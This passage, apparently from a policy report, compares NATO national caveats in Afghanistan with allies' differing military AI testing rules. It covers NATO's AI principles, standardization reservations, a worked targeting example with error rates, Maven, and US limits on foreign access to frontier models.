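- In Germany, parliament must approve every deployment and renews each mandate yearly, so ministers write restrictions that they expect it to accept. When fighting spread north in April 2009, the defence minister lifted some limits on offensive operations. Members of parliament's defence committee found out in July.
- In France, the president decides. Jacques Chirac kept the main French force in Kabul, where there was little fighting. Nicolas Sarkozy, who took office in 2007 and wanted more influence in NATO, moved troops to the more dangerous east.
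- In Canada, the head of the armed forces made most of the decisions. General Ray Henault imposed strict limits, partly because Canadian soldiers had beaten a Somali prisoner to death in 1993. Hillier, who had found such limits maddening in the Balkans, succeeded Henault in 2005 and removed most of them.

Canada had minority governments from 2004, which makes it an awkward case because the theory predicts that such governments will compromise. Saideman and Auerswald reply that the opposition parties were too divided to impose conditions. That is plausible, but they developed the part of the theory about individual leaders from these same interviews, so the Canadian and French cases illustrate that part more than they test it.

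Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Feeling threatened by terrorism doesn't seem to have made governments loosen their caveats, since Spain was inflexible even after the Madrid bombings of 2004, which killed 191 people. Public opinion doesn't predict caveats well either. Average support for the mission was 21 percent in Poland, which had loose caveats, and 38 percent in Germany, which had tight ones. Military culture may explain some of Germany's caution, but it changes too slowly to explain why Canada's rules changed within a year or so of Hillier's promotion.

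Frost-Nielsen's 2017 article on conditional commitments compares Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway in Libya. As Mello summarises it, bargaining at home, pressure from allies and leaders' aversion to risk each help explain at least one of the three cases. Domestic politics mostly determines whether a government imposes caveats, while outside pressure affects which kind it chooses. This fits Saideman and Auerswald's emphasis on domestic politics but gives allies more influence over the details. However, the evidence comes from only three small European states in one short campaign.

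### Attempts to get rid of them

The Parliamentary Assembly's resolution of November 2005 urged governments to eliminate undeclared caveats and to minimize and regularly review declared ones. A year later, at a summit in Riga, the leaders of NATO's 26 members agreed to remove some of their caveats in Afghanistan. According to NATO (2006), Secretary General Jaap de Hoop Scheffer announced that about 26,000 of ISAF's 32,000 troops were now "more useable". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Out of Riga* put the figure at 20,000. Neither figure is very informative, because "more useable" troops could still be confined to one province.

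The leaders also accepted an exception for emergencies, and RFE/RL quoted an explanation that "one man and only one man", the ISAF commander, would decide what counted as one. The Congressional Research Service reported that France and Italy had lifted their caveats at the summit. In practice the change was smaller. French training teams still had to phone Paris in 2008, and Saideman and Auerswald rated Italy's caveats as tight through 2009. Voice of America reported in March 2010 that restrictions were still hindering commanders in the field. NATO's current secretary general was still making the same complaint in October 2025, after the war in Afghanistan had ended.

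The clearest improvements came when Canada and France changed the people in charge. Auerswald and Saideman doubt that pressing allies or agreeing on emergency clauses can do much more, because no government willingly gives up control of its own troops.

### The case for caveats

Caveats make reluctant governments willing to send troops. NATO decides by consensus, and Auerswald and Saideman argue that if members had to take part fully in every operation, they would vote against most of them. Many governments also face legal limits. Mello notes that Japan, Sweden and Switzerland forbid their forces to take part in offensive operations, and that Finland and Ireland need a UN mandate to send troops. Without caveats, such countries may send no troops.

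A government also remains responsible for what its soldiers do under someone else's command. Mello and Saideman (2019) write in *The politics of multinational military operations* that each contingent needs someone who can refuse an order that is immoral, illegal or "just plain stupid". Jackson's refusal to block the runways at Pristina is a good example, since doing so might have led to a fight with Russian troops.

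The argument about participation has limits, because a heavily restricted contingent can be more of a burden to its allies than a help. In Iraq, Japanese troops were not allowed to secure their own perimeter and relied on Dutch soldiers to do it. A Thai battalion's rules barred it from leaving its camp. Both governments could say they had joined the coalition, which had political value for Washington, but their troops were of little use in a fight.

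### How far does this apply to AI exemptions?

Most caveats in Afghanistan tightened the rules for the troops they covered, and the alliance lost the use of those troops. A state that exempts its targeting system from independent testing loosens the rules instead, which adds risk for people near the targets and for any ally that relies on the system. NATO's troubles in Afghanistan are therefore poor evidence that military exemptions make AI less safe.

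Kosovo is a closer parallel. KFOR's job included protecting minorities, so a soldier whose government forbade the use of force against arsonists fell short of the common standard. The caveat loosened the standard for protecting minorities, even though it restricted the soldier.

The case for caveats does not transfer well to AI safety standards either. A contingent that may only guard an airport still does something useful, usually under rules at least as strict as everyone else's. A government that exempts its targeting systems adds nothing to the standard's protection for those systems, though it may comply elsewhere. Domestic law is also a weaker excuse for exemptions, because constitutions often restrict sending soldiers abroad but rarely specify who tests a weapon.

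NATO's remedies would also be dangerous to copy. The alliance wanted fewer caveats to give its commanders more freedom, and at Riga it let the commander who needed the troops decide what counted as an emergency. A similar clause in an AI standard would let the officer who wants an untested system decide when to skip the test. Even the Pentagon's waiver for autonomous weapons requires the Deputy Secretary's approval.

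The lesson about disclosure does carry over to AI. The Parliamentary Assembly accepted that sovereign states may set the terms of their participation, but wanted them to tell all the other participants before a deployment. AI partners need that rule even more than NATO did, because a hidden exemption may go unnoticed until the system fails, and perhaps even afterwards, while a hidden caveat is exposed when a unit refuses an order.

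Disclosure also makes planning possible. Hillier could use other contingents because he knew which ones were flexible. Coalition staff who know that A's targeting system is untested can have a second team check its recommendations, or give the task to another country. Either choice gives A's partners more work, much as caveats in Afghanistan left more of the fighting to Canadians, Danes and Britons.

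Housen's trip to the Panjshir Valley suggests that compliance with caveats must also be checkable. Belgium had a strict written rule but no way to find out whether its colonel followed it. If A promises to use its untested system only to defend its own bases, its partners need logs of where the system ran.

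## Can allies use each other's AI systems if their safety rules differ?

Allies can share AI systems without identical safety rules if the ally receiving a system's output knows how its partner tested the system and has another way to check the output. NATO's 32 members have agreed on principles for military AI, but not on a common test or on what they should tell each other about a model when they pass on its results.

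### Six principles and a missing standard

NATO's first AI strategy, from October 2021, commits the alliance and its members to six Principles of Responsible Use, which apply to every type of military AI throughout its life cycle.

| Principle | What it requires | What each ally still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Compliance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where applicable | Its own national law |
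| Responsibility and accountability | Appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility | Which person is responsible |
| Explainability and traceability | Systems that people can appropriately understand and review | How much explanation is enough |
| Reliability | Well-defined uses, and testing within those uses | Who tests, and what counts as a pass |
| Governability | The ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system | How quickly a stop must work |
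| Bias mitigation | Active steps to minimise unintended bias in systems and data | How much bias is tolerable |

The governability principle is close to the stop rule in the targeting example. The reliability principle is much looser than the testing rule, because testing may follow "established NATO and/or national certification procedures". An ally whose defence ministry tests its own system complies, and so does an ally that insists on an outside tester. These two allies can then disagree about whether a system is fit to use without either breaking the principle.

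Allied leaders endorsed a revised NATO AI strategy in July 2024. NATO now wants "growing interoperability between all AI systems" and the key elements of an alliance-wide testing network, which would draw on test centres affiliated with DIANA, its innovation agency. DIANA had 182 such centres in 28 countries by March 2024, though it covers many technologies besides AI. NATO also acknowledges in the strategy that it needs to know more about which testers and certification bodies exist before it can recommend good practice.

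A certification standard was supposed to fill in the details. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began writing one in February 2023 and expected to finish that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption*, updated on 9 November 2026, lists the start of that work but not the standard's adoption, so NATO has probably not issued it, almost three years after the deadline.

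The standard might not help much with the targeting example anyway. NATO describes it as a process standard, so it would probably deal more with how a team builds and reviews a system than with how often the system may be wrong. NATO's own bodies will have to comply with the standard, but member states may choose whether to use the board's tools. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* points out that the alliance has no way to enforce AI standards. The Pentagon and NATO have developed a toolkit based on the six principles, but Breaking Defense reported that the NATO version was not public.

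Allied leaders agreed in 2025 to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months, under a plan that encourages them to "accept risk". Some systems will probably be in use before allies have a common standard for testing them.

### What reservations did to artillery shells

NATO has long written common technical rules through standardization agreements, or STANAGs. *AAP-03, Edition K, Version 1*, NATO's directive on producing these documents, requires the allies' approval to take on the task, again to begin ratification, and again to promulgate the finished agreement. The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO* explains that members can agree to introduce a standard in whole or in part, with or without reservations. They then try to implement it according to their own priorities. An ally can therefore ratify a standard without reservations and still be years away from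 meeting it.

Other allies can look up the reservations, but not always where an engineer would look first. NATO's *ADatP-34 Volume 1* has a page for recording them, but a note limits which ones it includes. NATO's *NISP Volume 2*, a catalogue of interoperability standards, lists the ratified agreements but not the reservations, which are in a separate database.

Artillery ammunition shows how little this kind of disclosure can achieve. In October 2023 Siebold reported that Admiral Rob Bauer, then chair of NATO's Military Committee, had said 14 members reserved the right to deviate from the standard for 155-millimetre shells. Bauer said this meant there were 14 different types of shell. The reservations were on record, yet the differences still hampered deliveries to Ukraine. A NATO official admitted that the shell standards had looked "good on paper" but worked less well in combat, according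 to Militarnyi's *Reuters: NATO summit to agree on standardization of 155-mm shells*.

The reservations were probably more a symptom of the loss of common standards than its cause. Bauer blamed that loss on a shrinking defence market, and noted that a manufacturer whose shell fits only its own gun can force customers to keep buying from it. NATO's members promised "transparent compliance with NATO standards" in July 2023, according to European Security & Defence, but transparency would not have removed manufacturers' commercial motive to make incompatible shells.

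Technical data did help. Fiorenza reports in *Future Artillery 2024* that speakers at a closed conference called Ukraine the most interoperable country in Europe, because it could fire American shells and European NATO members could not. The United States had sent Ukraine the fire tables, which give gunners the figures to enter into their guns' computers. These tables give gunners enough information to use a different shell safely, rather than just warning them that it is different, as a reservation does. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent would be a test report and a description of the model and its training data.

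### One recommendation, two sets of rules

In the targeting example, ally A has exempted its model from independent testing. The model analyzes satellite images and classifies a vehicle near a village as a missile launcher. Ally B has the only aircraft in range, but its rules forbid it to rely on a targeting system that no independent body has tested.

B's officers may not even know which model produced the report. Major General Paul Lynch, a British officer who directs intelligence policy at NATO, described this problem at a conference in May 2026. In his hypothetical, two allies each train a model on their own images and labels, then send a NATO commander contradictory reports. The commander would have to know whose model produced each report, what data went into it, what assumptions its makers had documented and how confident the model had to be before it reported anything. Breaking Defense's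 *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* quotes Lynch as saying that the alliance will decide in the next three years whether its rules come before or after the technology.

The confidence threshold matters because it affects both how many launchers A's model finds and how many other vehicles it flags by mistake. In an area with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them launchers, the model might flag 90 percent of the launchers and 5 percent of the other vehicles at a loose setting. At a strict setting, it might flag 60 percent of the launchers and 1 percent of the others.

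| Setting | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Strict | 12 | 10 | 55% |

B would receive the same message in both cases, "launcher at these coordinates". Without the threshold and the error rates, it cannot tell whether that message is right about a quarter of the time or about half the time. It has four main choices:

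| B's choice | Cost to B | Cost to A and other allies |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to act | The launcher may fire or escape | Somebody else has to carry out the strike |
| Retest the model | Weeks of work, and more after each major update | A must give B's testers access, which could expose the model's weaknesses |
| Accept it on trust | B abandons its own rule and answers for any mistake | Little at first, but A has less reason to test |
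| Restrict its use | An analyst has to check every recommendation | A must share the original images |

Refusal is the easiest choice to defend legally, but like a national caveat on troops, it passes the work to allies with looser rules. If those allies have not tested the model either, B's refusal does less to protect the village than to keep B's conscience clear.

Retesting is the most thorough option and the slowest. If a system fails in one case in 100, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent at 299 tests. B therefore needs about 300 consecutive successes to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is under 1 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it is under 0.1 percent. The tests also have to resemble real use, so images of launchers in a desert would not help much in a Baltic forest. B can't do any of this while the launcher is in range,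 so it has to test the model before the operation.

Accepting the report on trust can be sensible if a false alarm does little harm. If A's model warns that a missile is heading for B's base, B's soldiers should take shelter without asking who tested the model, since a false alarm would only keep them in a bunker for an hour. A strike would require far more checking. Relying on the model for a strike without that checking would also extend A's exemption to B's operations, although B's government never granted one.

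The remaining option, restriction, is usually B's best choice when it has a little time. B can treat the report as a tip about where to look and have its own analyst study the original image. Suppose the analyst confirms 90 percent of real launchers and rejects 80 percent of false alarms. The share of flags that are correct then rises from 27 to 62 percent at the loose setting, and from 55 to about 84 percent at the strict one. This improvement depends on the analyst making different mistakes from the model. If a decoy fools both, or if the analyst relies on a copy of A's model, the second check adds very little.

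### Maven in NATO

A common supplier would remove some of these difficulties. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines military data and supports planning and targeting. SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* reports that the system became fully operational in June 2026, with security approval for classified networks, and now has more than 10,000 users. NATO uses it to track Russian troops and plan operations, according to 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Times.

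Individual NATO members are buying Palantir's Maven too. Poland signed a contract in November (Adamowski (2026), *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Udinmwen (2026), in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, puts its value at $300 million. Germany's armed forces still decline to use the software, even though Palantir says that neither it nor the American government can switch off NATO's system (Seyfferth (2026), in *Palantir versichert Europa*). The American officers who run NATO's version also say that the alliance owns the data, hosts it on its own servers and controls every update.

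B can't learn how often Maven is wrong from these assurances, which concern control, or from approval to run on a classified network, which concerns security.

One feature of NATO's system would help B directly. Allies have long attached conditions to the intelligence they share, and officers had to remember to respect them. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who is in charge of AI for the Maven task force, told SIGNAL Media that if a country marks an image "not for targeting", the software can now keep it out of the targeting process. This makes the national caveat visible to everyone and prevents people from ignoring it by accident.

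NATO could mark AI models in the same way. A label such as "tested only by the developer's own ministry" would let B's staff read A's recommendation as a tip, while the software kept it out of B's strike orders. Each label would have to stay attached to the data, so that a recommendation drawn from ten sources carried the strictest condition on any of them. The system would also depend on A filling in the label honestly.

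A drawback of common software is that if A and B check a target with the same model, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two separately built systems. The task force measures its progress in days or weeks, which it contrasts with the years that earlier interoperability work took. This speed is good for users, but the results of an independent test of last month's version may no longer apply to the one in use.

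### Do different rules really divide allies?

Before NATO adopted its AI principles, CEPA, a Washington think tank, warned that one ally might field a system that another could not use, because developers' choices about data and acceptable outcomes reflect their own government's rules. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argued more broadly in 2020 that AI could complicate allied operations and decision-making.

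Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, compared the policies of the United States and six allies for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. France and Australia had the most detailed public positions, Britain and Canada were still developing theirs, and Germany and the Netherlands had only begun. The allies mostly agreed. All wanted to comply with existing law, keep humans responsible and look for ethical risks during design. They differed mainly in how they brought civilian ideas about trustworthy AI into defence.

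Stanley-Lockman nevertheless concluded that a failure to align would "inevitably undermine" allies' ability to work together. Part of the argument is that if some countries set a higher bar for the systems they contribute, others may feel they are unfairly bearing more of the risk to life, as happened with caveats in Afghanistan. But "inevitably" is too strong for a forecast made when only the United States had adopted ethical principles for military AI. The comparison also left out autonomous weapons, where disagreement is probably sharpest.

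A newer paper from the GLOBSEC US Foundation (2026) treats competing approaches as a smaller risk than "unmanaged decoupling" between NATO, which puts interoperability first, and the EU, which wants more control over its own technology. The paper predicts that choices in the next two to three years will determine whether the two stay compatible.

Another, more practical view is that most allied systems can't exchange enough data for their safety rules to matter. ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* gives the example of a French radar that may not be able to send raw data to an Israeli command system because different manufacturers built them with proprietary software. Link 16, NATO's secure standard for sharing battlefield data, carries fairly limited information. CSIS likewise puts system compatibility first among NATO's practical obstacles and standards for responsible use third.

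This view is right that the data problem comes first, since B can't decide whether to trust A's recommendation until it can receive one. But as Maven and similar systems solve that problem, more recommendations will reach allies whose rules forbid acting on them. Lynch already thinks the alliance's path to better intelligence runs "primarily through governance". His job as NATO's intelligence policy director may incline him to say so, but the contradictory reports in his example would be just as hard to resolve if both arrived in a perfect common format.

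### Will allies get access to American models?

Testing an ally's model requires access to it, and the American government has shown that it can withdraw access quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals anywhere, including those it employed. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the company cut off every customer to avoid breaking the order. The government cited national security and a disputed flaw in the models' safeguards.

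American companies benefited first when the restrictions eased. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported on 26 June, in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, that some of them could use Mythos again. Wider access returned after weeks of negotiations, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models*. The article also cited a CNBC report that companies now needed government approval for their lists of trusted partners. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said participation was voluntary. The Center for American Progress considers the arrangement voluntary "in name only".

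European governments were already frustrated that only a few countries, including Britain, could at first evaluate Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. Washington had also widened allied access at times, and *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a policy that swung back and forth. It also reports that the July summit in Ankara was expected to avoid the subject in public. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that some foreign governments doubted whether they could depend on the United States. In October the US government had still not published its framework for advanced models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed among the unknowns whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

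The June order covered two models for a few weeks and did not concern targeting. But if A's system had run on one of them, B's testers could not lawfully have examined it because they are foreign nationals, so retesting would no longer have been an option for B. A promise of access in B's contract with the supplier would not have helped, since the supplier had to obey its own government. B would need that promise from A's government, ideally with a test report that B could keep.

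The episode has also strengthened the case in Europe for home-grown models. RUSI notes that a group of British companies, including BAE Systems, plans a "fully sovereign" one. More national models would make contradictory reports like those in Lynch's example more common. They would also let allies check each other better, because two models with different makers and training data are less likely to both mistake the same tractor for a launcher.
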